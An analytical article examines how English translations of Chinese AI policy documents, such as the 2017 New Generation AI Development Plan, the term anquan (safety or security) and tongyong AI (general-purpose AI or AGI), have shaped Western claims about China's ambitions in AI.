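# Mistranslations that shaped Western claims about Chinese AI intentions

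## How Chinese AI policy texts reach English readers

China sets out its plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in Chinese, through documents from the State Council (the cabinet), resolutions of the Communist Party's Central Committee, speeches by Xi Jinping and technical standards. Most people who argue about those plans in English cannot read the originals, so they rely on translations, and often on a few phrases quoted out of context, such as "military-civil fusion" or "the world's primary AI innovation center". Some of these phrases encourage the belief that China is racing for dominance in AI, while others encourage the hope that Beijing shares Western worries about the technology and will cooperate on safety.

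A Chinese phrase may have several English translations that a competent translator could defend. Strictly speaking, a mistranslation gives the phrase a meaning that the Chinese does not have. Many disputes over translated phrases involve something milder, such as a fair but loaded word or an accurately translated sentence taken out of context.

### From a speech to a policy claim

*Translation Matters*, by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, gives the fullest account of how a translated phrase spread in English, though the phrase is not about AI. It traces a line from a 2013 speech by Xi Jinping, part of which the Party journal Qiushi published in 2019. The line ends with 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". In November 2020 the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff quoted it in a report on China as "a future where we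 will win the initiative and have the dominant position", and concluded from it that China seeks global hegemony. Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, cited the same translation in an article whose headline called for an end to the debate over China's intentions.

The slogan changed at every stage of its path into English, until the headline presented a stock exhortation as proof of a plan. The Chinese is a list, punctuated with a mark used only for lists, and its last item is the future. The English turned it into a sequence that ends in dominance. The word youshi (优势) can mean "dominant position", according to standard dictionaries, but official English versions of the slogan usually have "advantage" or "advantages". The context was also lost. Xi was urging Party members to build a better socialism inside China, and Johnston found officials using the same slogan about high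 technology in Hunan province and about correcting the faults of lazy young cadres. Only one of 381 articles on Xi's diplomatic thought in a Chinese database contained the slogan.

Johnston allows that internal Party documents might support the State Department's reading, though he knows of none that do, and that other evidence might support its conclusion. He finds only that this sentence is not enough evidence for what the report concluded from it.

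### Who translates, and for whom

The Chinese state produces some of the English translations itself. Civil servants in the foreign ministry's translation department, most of them Party members, write official versions of speeches and policy papers for foreign readers, while the Chinese originals address people at home. Sabine Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* compared passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy texts of 2013 to 2019 with their official English versions. More than half of the texts contained differences, and most of the serious ones changed the intentions a reader would infer. In 70 percent of the substantive differences, the Chinese showed more ambition at odds with existing international rules. For example, in the Chinese report to the 19th Party Congress, the government intends to accelerate the transformation of global governance, whereas in the official English it has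 only encouraged the evolution of global governance.

Mokry studied foreign policy rather than AI, and most of Xi's domestic speeches in her sample showed no differences. Still, her result suggests that Beijing's own English translations may not reliably convey what Beijing meant. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls the official translations "never right", according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*, but that is an exaggeration. The translations are also now easy to check. Google Translate and DeepL caught every difference of degree that Mokry had found and about 95 percent or more of the substantive ones.

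Much of the English translation of Chinese AI policy in circulation comes from a few groups outside the Chinese government. One of them, DigiChina, analyses Chinese technology policy from primary sources and is funded mainly by the Ford Foundation. It began in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank, and has published from Stanford University since March 2021. Its best-known translation is probably that of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released in July 2017 (the 2017 plan). Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania produced this translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), within twelve days of the plan's release. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) later reposted it, so its word choices also reached military readers. In *Unpacking China's Global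 AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025), Webster, who edits DigiChina, said that translation has since become a less important part of the project.

CASI also runs a translation series, *In Their Own Words*, which uses both expert and machine translation. Its introduction states that the Party and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) regard Chinese characters as "their first cipher", a way to conceal their thinking from the West. A reader who starts from that premise will look for hidden aims even in documents that Beijing released to the public, such as the 2017 plan.

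Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also writes for a government audience. CSET's *Who We Are* names national security policymakers as the people it advises, and offers to translate foreign-language AI documents on request. Ben Murphy, who manages the translations, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency. CSET is unusually open about its translation choices. Its translators explain difficult terms in footnotes, and Murphy gives alternative renderings in the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* and marks some entries as tentative.

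The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, founded Interpret: China in February 2022 for policymakers, companies, journalists and the wider public. CSIS picks documents based on their authors' standing, how widely others cite them, and whether they give the official line or a new argument. It concedes that translation "often requires subjective judgments". Interpret: China published Johnston's critique, which faults Brands, a member of the project's advisory board.

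Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI translates government texts as well as many pieces by journalists and researchers. Ding calls the translations "informal and unofficial". When a quotation appears outside the newsletter, a careless reader could easily mistake commentary for policy. For example, ChinAI's *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025) opens with a confident forecast that China will be "fully AI-ized" in ten years. The forecast comes from a commentary on a State Council document, published by the Chinese technology outlet Synced.

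Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, searches official texts for signs of concern about risk. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, highlighted a mention of "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems" in the official summary of a leaders' meeting, calling it one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document. That may well be right. But someone who read only the passages that interest Concordia would form a different picture of Chinese policy from someone who read only those that interest CASI, even if every translation were accurate.

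*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compared 335 Chinese texts from CSIS's Interpret: China archive with their English versions. It found that the archive shaped the texts' meaning more by selecting and framing them than by departing from the Chinese. The selection and framing most often centred on security competition and economic development. The material CSIS files under AI includes a labour scholar's analysis of the job market and two articles about the war in Ukraine.

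### Articles, plurals and missing subjects

Even a translator with no agenda has to add words that are not in the Chinese. Mandarin has no articles, so its grammar does not distinguish "a leading power" from "the leading power". In English, only the first allows for other leading powers. The page where DigiChina published the 2017 plan gives the plan's title once with "the" and once with "a".

Chinese nouns usually don't show whether they are singular or plural. Four characters in Xi's slogan, 赢得优势, became "win the advantage" in Johnston's literal version and "gain … advantages" in the state newspaper China Daily. Both translations are sound, but "win the advantage" suggests a contest with one winner, while the China Daily wording could describe ordinary business strengths, such as a firm's good suppliers.

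Chinese sentences can also omit the subject when the context makes it clear. DigiChina's translators added "China" in brackets before such clauses, including the one about seizing the strategic initiative. A journalist who copies the sentence will probably drop the brackets, which are the only sign that a translator supplied the word.

Vocabulary causes more trouble than grammar, because a Chinese word often covers ground that English divides between two.

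### Anquan: safety and security

Anquan (安全) is the most important such word in AI policy. It covers both safety and security, which English speakers in technical fields distinguish. In *China*, an essay on Chinese nuclear policy, Xie cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's formal definitions, under which nuclear safety concerns accidents and nuclear security concerns theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Chinese nuclear experts needed to tell the two apart, so they adopted another word, anbao (安保), for security.

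The drafters of China's AI standards used one word, anquan, for both "safety" and "security". A national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025, has the word twice in its title, once inside the compound for "cybersecurity" and once on its own. The Chinese authors' English title uses "basic security requirements", but CSET's full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), uses "Basic Safety Requirements" because, according to a footnote, the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The translators switched to "security" for code audits and software vulnerabilities, which makes sense. But they also translated the same Chinese words, anquan guifan (安全规范), in the titles of two companion standards, one on data labelling and one on training data, as "Safety Specifications" and "Security Specifications".

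CSET's distinction also leaves out a good part of what the standard regulates. The standard lists 31 types of risk and requires that at least 90 percent of sampled outputs contain none of them. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) describes an earlier draft as concerned chiefly with content that the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of one-party rule. A chatbot that criticises one-party rule has neither had an engineering accident nor been sabotaged. The concern is regime security, which Chinese officials treat as a separate category of AI risk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security listed six principal risks from the technology, including a threat to the political regime.

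"Security" can mislead in the other direction. The Synced article that Ding translated counts 12 uses of "security" in the State Council document. The risks it then mentions are unexplainable models, hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination. An American AI researcher would call the first two safety problems and the third a fairness problem, but a defence analyst who saw only the count might think of different risks. Webster gave Hendrix both translations of a stock phrase in Chinese regulation, "secure and controllable or safe and controllable".

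Hopes of cooperation have rested on the word *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw a "surprising consensus" in the pledge between leading developers in China and abroad on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote more broadly that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes both claims. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped draft the generative AI standards, which list violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Sample questions for such tests treat efforts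 to preserve Uyghur culture as a danger to national unity.

The objection is strong against Clark's sentence and weaker against Singer's. A company can test its models for political obedience because the law requires it and also test them for dangerous capabilities, and the first practice is no evidence that the second is a sham. "Safety and security" is about as faithful a translation as English allows. Readers introduce the error when they shorten it to "safety" and assume the word means the same thing in Beijing as in San Francisco.

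Names can mislead in the same way. The body that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before anquan ("safety" or "security") and calls the body a research network.

### Four faults and one test

A claim built on a translated phrase can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different corrections.

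A translator may give a word the wrong sense. *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, which the South China Morning Post first ran in October 2025 and Pearls and Irritations republished, describes a possible case. Rush Doshi, later a China official in the Biden White House, had translated *xianshouqi*, a board-game term, as "offensive moves". Analysts at the RAND Corporation preferred "taking the initiative". RAND has withdrawn their report for further review, so their judgement needs independent support. The term's literal meaning, "first hand", does seem to favour their translation, since moving first need not mean attacking.

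A loaded translation is harder to correct than a false one, because the translator can defend it as literal. The Chinese government used to translate xuanchuan (宣传), its term for publicity and outside communication, as "propaganda". Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse* notes that this is the literal equivalent, but the English word implies deceit.

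A quotation can lose its context even when its wording changes little. In 2023 a camera recorded Xi saying goodbye to Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin. Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, two prominent American critics of Beijing, quoted Xi as saying that he and Putin were driving changes unseen for a century, and concluded that he saw himself as an architect of world turmoil. The South China Morning Post's version is closer to "This is also part of the changes", followed by a suggestion to work together. The clip begins too late to show what "this" referred to, which a longer recording might reveal but a better translation could not.

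Selective quotation can mislead readers without any mistranslation. The 2017 plan includes a call to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology, an admission that China lags behind developed countries, and an instruction to minimise risk. Anyone can quote one of these accurately and leave out the others.

These faults can be sorted by applying the same four-step test to every disputed phrase. The first step is to examine the Chinese phrase's grammar and its use in comparable documents. The second is to list the translations that this evidence allows. Beijing's official English version counts as evidence but is not decisive, for the reasons Mokry found. The third is to identify who used which translation and what they argued from it, since a translator is not to blame for a headline based on their work. The fourth is to substitute the best alternative translation into the argument and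 check whether the conclusion still follows.

The State Department's inference about hegemony fails if the phrase is translated as "win the advantage" instead of "have the dominant position", so the claim needs other evidence. Singer's claim about company safeguards still holds when "safety and security" is written out in full, because it rests on the testing that the firms promised. Clark's claim that the two sides fear the same risks does not follow from the pledge.

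## The 2017 plan's goal for 2030

In DigiChina's translation, the best-known line of the 2017 plan sets a goal for China's AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030, making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center". US officials have since accused China of aiming to surpass or displace the United States by about the same date, and at least one headline has used the stronger word "dominate". Translation explains part of that escalation, but less than one might expect.

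*新一代人工智能发展规划*, issued by China's State Council in 2017, gives the 2030 goal as 总体达到世界领先水平，成为世界主要人工智能创新中心. Translated word for word, it says that AI theory, technology and application "overall reach world leading level, become world main AI innovation centre". The verb "become" has no subject of its own, so translators supply "China", which nobody disputes.

### The English versions

On 20 July 2017, the day the plan was released, the Chinese government's website published a short English summary, Gov.cn's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017). The state newspaper China Daily also reported on the plan in Zhang's *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017), and the Associated Press followed a day later with Mcdonald's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (2017). DigiChina's four translators published their translation on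 1 August with a set of commentaries, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). Elsa Kania, one of the translators, used a different adjective in her commentary from the one in the translation.

The Foundation for Law and International Affairs made its own complete translation of the plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In December the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) summarizes the plan in its database of AI policies as *National New Generation AI Plan*.

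| Source | What China should become by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" |
| Kania, in Creemers and colleagues | a "premier innovation center" |
| CNAS | the world's "premier AI innovation center" |
| OECD | the "primary" center for AI innovation |
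| Mcdonald | "a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation" |
| Gov.cn | "a global innovation center in this field" |
| Zhang | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" |

### "Primary" or "major", "the" or "a"

The adjective, zhuyao (主要), can mean either the single main thing or the major members of a group, and the 2017 plan uses it both ways. The State Council refers to 世界主要发达国家 when describing foreign governments' AI strategies, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries". In the goal for 2025, AI becomes the zhuyao force behind China's industrial upgrading, which DigiChina translates as "the main driving force".

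The phrase about developed countries is the closer parallel because it also puts "world" and zhuyao directly before a noun and concerns the standing of countries. The translators therefore had a good precedent for "major" in their own text. "Primary" is at the strong end of the range of possible translations, but it is defensible because the 2025 goal, only a few lines earlier, uses the same verb, "become".

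The goal can also be translated too weakly. The drafters used zhongyao (重要), "important", for the influence that China should have in AI research by 2030, but chose the stronger zhuyao for the innovation centre. Gov.cn and Zhang leave out the adjective, which makes the goal sound more modest than it is. Mokry found the same tendency in official English versions of foreign policy texts.

"Premier" is harder to defend. In English it suggests first in rank or quality, and Chinese has other words for that, such as shouyao (首要, "foremost"). Kania softened the term by writing "a" premier centre. In CNAS's article this became "the world's" premier centre, which removed the softening.

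Chinese has no articles, so the sentence can be translated with either "a" or "the". The English possessive hides this choice, because "the world's major AI innovation center" would still mean that there is only one. The Foundation's translators chose the milder adjective, but "the major ... center of the world" also means that there is only one, just as DigiChina's version does. Mcdonald's "a principal world center" avoids the problem and is the most faithful of the eight versions to this part of the Chinese. It appeared the day after the plan's release.

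Two other passages in the State Council's plan support "a". The 2030 sentence ends by describing the goal as a foundation for entering the front ranks of innovative countries, and the later list of tasks calls for China's AI to join "the world's front ranks" (跻身世界前列). Both passages use the verb jishen (跻身), which means to gain a place among others. However, just below the 2030 sentence, the plan calls for occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology, a military metaphor for ground that only one side holds. The evidence for "a" is therefore good but not conclusive.

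### The missing "overall"

Translators drop zongti (总体), "overall", more often than any other word. DigiChina, the Foundation and Mcdonald leave it out of the 2030 goal, although DigiChina and the Foundation keep it in the 2020 goal.

The plan's goal for 2025 is for only "some" (部分) technologies and applications to be world-leading. By 2030 the field should be world-leading overall, which is a much larger ambition but still leaves room for weak spots. Without the word "overall", a reader may think that China intends to lead in every branch of AI. The OECD summary makes that claim, with "the world's leading levels in all AI theories, technologies and applications", which is a mistranslation in the strict sense. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a summary on a Chinese law website, correctly says that China's AI "will generally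 be world-leading", but it omits the innovation centre.

The State Council evidently thought that several countries or companies could be "world-leading" at once. In 2017 it already considered China's voice and image recognition world-leading, while ranking the country second in the world for AI papers and patents and admitting large gaps in algorithms and high-end chips. It also wanted "a number of" world-leading companies by 2020. Still, China would not meet the 2030 goal if it trailed the United States in every area of AI that year.

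Translation errors have also understated the plan's goals. The plan distinguishes between an "advanced" level (先进), which China should match by 2020, and a higher "leading" level (领先). Its 2030 goal is for industrial competitiveness to reach the leading level, but the Foundation's translation renders this as "the international advanced level".

### Three steps and two sets of figures

The plan sets two size targets for each of its three steps, one for the core AI industry and one for the related industries it should stimulate.

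| By | Level of China's AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The core target implies growth of about 21 percent a year through the 2020s. At the exchange rate Gov.cn used in 2017, the core target of 1 trillion yuan was about $148 billion, and the related figure of 10 trillion yuan was about $1.5 trillion. Mistaking the related figure for the core one therefore overstates the 2030 target tenfold.

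The mistake is easy to make because one trillion yuan appears twice, as the 2020 target for related industries and the 2030 target for the core industry. The State Council does not define either category alongside the targets, and it uses the vague word guimo (规模), "scale", which Gov.cn translated as "total output value". DigiChina's translation of the 2020 target is also confusing. It says the core industry will exceed 150 billion yuan, "and exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries", which reads as if the related industries would push the core above a trillion. In the Chinese, the core industry pushes the related industries above a trillion.

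Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) reported the two sets of figures separately. Feldman (2017), writing for TOP500, a website that ranks supercomputers, gave only the larger figure, saying that AI would be worth 10 trillion yuan, or $1.49 trillion, to China's economy by 2030. This is defensible because he was counting the use of AI as well as its development, but readers could easily mistake the figure for the size of the AI industry.

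Yicai Global, a Chinese financial news service, ran a headline about a "USD222 billion industry by 2020", ten times the core target of about $22 billion. The error probably came from reading yi (亿), which means 100 million, as "billion". The plan's figure of 1500亿 is 150 billion yuan, but that misreading turns it into 1.5 trillion yuan, or $222 billion at the 2017 exchange rate.

The journalist Garrison Lovely used the core target to argue that China was planning ordinary industrial growth. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete in November 2024, he converted 1 trillion yuan into about $190 billion "in today's dollars". He compared this with the data company Statista's 2030 forecasts of $827 billion for the world AI market, $224 billion for the American market and $155 billion for the Chinese market. He concluded that the target was only a little more optimistic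 than the forecast for China and "would actually fall short of global dominance".

Lovely was right to use the figure for the core AI industry. The figure for related industries is nearly twice Statista's number for the whole world, even at the 2017 exchange rate, so it must measure something else. Lovely probably adjusted his conversion for American inflation since 2017. Without that adjustment, the target is $148 billion, slightly below the forecast for China, which makes his point a little stronger.

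But the comparison has weaknesses. Market forecasts usually count what customers in a country spend, while the plan's target is the size of China's industry, which could also sell abroad. A forecast made in 2024 also doesn't show how ambitious a target was in 2017, before seven years of growth that the plan may have encouraged. The main weakness is that money measures only part of the goal. China could have the best AI research in the world and a smaller market than the United States. Lovely's figures are good evidence against reading the money targets as a bid for dominance, but they don't address the plan's wording about a world-leading level.

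### "Leader" in the first press reports

The word "leader" appeared in English almost at once, including in Chinese state media. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that Wang Zhigang, vice minister of science and technology, saw the plan as a major step towards "making the country a global leader in science and technology". Wang was talking about science and technology as a whole. The corresponding phrase in the plan is probably 世界科技强国, "a world power in science and technology".

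In Mcdonald's story, the quoted sentence has "a principal world center", the first line has "a global leader", and the headline has "AI leadership". "A global leader" is a fair paraphrase of the Chinese. "Leadership" needs no article, so readers can't tell from the headline whether China would share the lead.

Caixin Global's headline put the goal five years too early, as "World Leader in AI by 2025", though the plan's 2025 step covers only some technologies. Feldman described the goal as making China "the world leader". The strongest wording was in an entry by Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, which gave the goal as "unquestioned world leader in such technology by 2030". The Chinese text has no equivalent of "unquestioned".

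Xinhua, Mcdonald, Caixin and Feldman all published before DigiChina's translation came out on 1 August, so its word "primary" can't have caused their wording. Reporters got "leader" from "world-leading" or from one another. The later translation gave a better quotation to people who already believed China was bidding for leadership.

CNAS's article quotes an agenda to "lead the world" in AI. The nearest match in DigiChina's translation is a call to "lead the world in new trends in the development of AI". The Chinese, 引领世界人工智能发展新潮流, is about leading a new wave of development, so the shortened quotation changes the meaning from setting a trend to leading the world outright.

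### How the translators read their own text

The four people who agreed on an English translation of the plan disagreed about what the plan meant. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* presents their commentaries in three parts, and the disagreement between them is the best available check on how far a translation can settle the plan's meaning.

Rogier Creemers, then at the Leiden Asia Centre, argued that the plan was "not a moonshot". The Moon landing had one clear objective, but he thought the plan was more like a list for Santa, with little about how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He also argued that some of its phrases were included to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers expected real resources to follow, but he thought it was wrong to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", because the drafters were concerned with domestic problems such as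 the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. If he was right about the bureaucracy, close study of a single adjective has limits, since the word may have been included to win a ministry's consent.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as the work of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and wanted to associate itself with AI. They also questioned what leadership in AI could mean, since a Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese but be unable to sell it for any other language. They expected Chinese firms to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030 but doubted that government planners would be the reason.

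Kania took the ambition most seriously. She pointed to the detailed agenda and the money behind it, and wrote that China might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She also listed weaknesses that the State Council had admitted, including a lack of major original results and a shortage of talent.

All of them worked from the same English sentence and the Chinese behind it, so translation cannot explain the differences. They come from how much each writer thought a Chinese planning document reveals about what will happen. DigiChina later looked back on the episode in *AI Policy and China* and suggested that even the drafters might call their 2030 targets "educated guesses".

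### "Surpass" and "displace" in US official documents

Kania forecast that China might surpass the United States, but later American documents describe this as China's intention.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, delivered its final report in March 2021. In the opening letter, its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Robert Work, wrote of a Chinese "ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade" (*Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*). The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* has nearly the same words, with the condition "if current trends do not change". Axios' headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), also has a condition but uses "dominate" instead of "surpass".

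"Within a decade" of 2021 is close to the plan's date of 2030, and the plan is the obvious public basis for the claim, though neither passage cites it. Elsewhere the commission called both countries leaders. SCMP's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* quotes it on the ties that link "the world's two AI leaders". In that sense, China was already a leader in 2021 without having displaced the United States.

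The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, went further in its annual threat assessment. It judged that China "almost certainly" has a strategy "to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030" (ODNI, 2025). A year later the director, Tulsi Gabbard, told a Senate committee that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

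The agencies' claim uses the plan's date but not its verb. In the plan's account of China's strategic situation and its goals for 2030, the State Council never names the United States. It refers to "developed countries" and a gap between them and China. It doesn't use "most influential" either, and its closest phrase is about having an important influence in AI research. The agencies may have secret evidence, and "almost certainly" suggests that they think it is strong. But neither public text gives any, so readers can't tell whether the claim rests on intelligence or on a reading of the 2017 plan.

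### The goal in 2025 and 2026

Beijing has issued newer plans that run to 2030, and they are a better guide to what it wants now. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, released on 26 August 2025, aims to get people and businesses to use AI. In CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2030 the "intelligent economy" should also be "a major growth pole in China's economic development". The policy's goals do not include a world ranking or an innovation centre.

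One phrase in *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) could start a new misunderstanding. CSET translates the policy's goal for 2027 as "we will take the lead in achieving broad and deep integration" of AI with six fields, including science, industry and consumption. The Chinese verb phrase is 率先实现, "be first to achieve". This could mean that China will achieve the integration before other countries, or that these six fields will achieve it before the rest of the economy. The second reading fits the timetable better, since the policy's goals expand from six fields in 2027 to the whole economy and society in 2035.

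ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compared the policy with the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration had published a month earlier. The American plan has a good deal about a race and domination, while the Chinese one "seems to posit China against itself" and never mentions the military. ChinaTalk sensibly warns that the Chinese armed forces surely have plans for AI and the foreign ministry surely follows the competition with Washington, so the policy shows what the state chose to make public about one part of its aims.

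The competitive language returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to guide policy up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also found calls to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Triolo, who in 2017 had stressed the ambitions of a declining ministry, now saw a "sharper, more security-driven technology agenda". He noted that the previous plan predated US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

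Neither of them reports a renewed promise to become the world's primary centre in any field. The State Council had already used the phrase "strategic initiative" in the opening pages of the 2017 plan. The view of AI as a contest between states, in which China must not depend on others, has lasted. For comparison, Chorzempa quotes the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Global Trade Alert wrongly attributed the word "dominance" to Beijing, when it appears in an official plan from Washington.

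Experts in Washington still read the Chinese plans in opposite ways. Four weeks after Gabbard's statement, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to "turbocharge a wide range of sectors and services". He named the 2017 plan and AI Plus as examples of national programmes.

### What a better translation changes

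In a careful translation, the 2030 goal is for China's AI theory, technology and applications to "reach a world-leading level overall" and for China to become "a major world centre of AI innovation". This wording supports only some of the claims that have been based on the sentence.

Both DigiChina's translation and the milder, more careful one support the claim that China wants to be one of the world's leaders in AI by 2030. Anyone who used the milder one to argue that Beijing had no great ambitions would be wrong.

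Whether this sentence supports the claim that China aims to displace the United States depends on the translation. If the world has only one primary centre of AI innovation, and it was in the United States in 2017, China can become that centre only by taking America's place, but it can become one of several major centres without doing so. The Chinese permits both readings, and the passages about joining the front ranks make the second more likely. A writer who cites the 2030 goal as proof of a plan to displace the United States is relying on "the" and "primary", and the Chinese requires neither. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

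None of the translations, including DigiChina's, implies dominance. A country can be the main source of new ideas in a field without controlling what others do with them. In its account of the international competition, the State Council's closest term to "dominance" is zhudaoquan (主导权), the leading or controlling role. It accuses the developed countries of trying to grasp that role in a new round of technological competition. DigiChina translated the term, rather mildly, as "the initiative".

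## General-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence

Most claims that Beijing is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, rest on the term tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能). Rengong zhineng means "artificial intelligence". Tongyong means "general" or "in common use", and its everyday opposite is zhuanyong (专用), "special-purpose". A translator can therefore write "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot that both drafts letters and debugs code, or "artificial general intelligence", which companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek say they aim to build. The difference matters in Washington, where a commission advising Congress proposed in 2024 that the United States fund a huge programme to reach AGI first.

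Three national texts contain the term: the 2017 plan, the official summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026.

### Two answers from one think tank

CSET employs people on both sides of the translation dispute. Its translators explained their choice of "general purpose AI" in a footnote to Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with a prominent Chinese AI scientist. They argued that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, whereas "AGI" implies AI that resembles human cognition.

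That may be right as a rule, but it fits Zhu poorly, because he was talking about AGI by the translators' definition. He founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and he told Yuan that general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on values. His test for such systems draws on the developmental tests that psychologists give to infants. CSET's own summary of the interview lists modelling human cognition among the routes he recommends.

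William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, argued the opposite in an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. They said the researcher Pei Wang proposed tongyong rengong zhineng for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang said their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They concluded that both countries have "the same endgame" in mind.

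Wang's coinage proves that the term can mean AGI, but not that a government drafter meant AGI, because tongyong is an ordinary adjective that anyone can put in front of "AI" without having heard of Wang. The parentheses are better evidence because they show how Chinese authors translate the term themselves, but none of the three national texts has them. The two camps also rely on impressions of frequency ("usually", "interchangeably") rather than counts. A sample of government documents, sorted by whether the context calls for human-level AI or only for versatile software, would be better evidence than either impression. Until someone produces one, readers have to work out the term's meaning from each text.

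### One research topic in the 2017 plan

The State Council's phrase is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, word for word "data-driven tongyong AI mathematical models and theories". If tongyong modifies "AI", the phrase refers to the mathematics of general AI, but if it modifies "models and theories", the phrase refers to generic mathematics that could serve many kinds of AI.

DigiChina translated the phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which most readers would understand in the second sense and then forget. The second "data" is a mistake, since the Chinese word is shuxue (数学), "mathematics". In an August 2017 comment on the internet forum LessWrong, Wei Dai found errors in the translation by Creemers and colleagues and retranslated part of the plan himself.

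In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson uses the translation "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Some English writers even put "AGI" in the phrase.

Another item in the plan's list mildly supports Johnson's wording. It covers swarm intelligence, in which many simple agents solve a problem together, and ends with 群体智能通用计算范式与模型, which DigiChina translates as "common swarm intelligence computing paradigms and models". The drafters put tongyong directly before "computing paradigms and models" there, but directly before "AI" in the disputed phrase, which suggests that they had general AI in mind.

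The disputed phrase is a very small part of the plan. It appears in a box of eight basic theory items for researchers to work on, ranging from machine learning to quantum computing. The first item, on big data, lists five topics, and the phrase is the last of them, just before "etc." The plan's goals for 2030 call for major breakthroughs in four kinds of AI (brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence), and general AI is not one of them.

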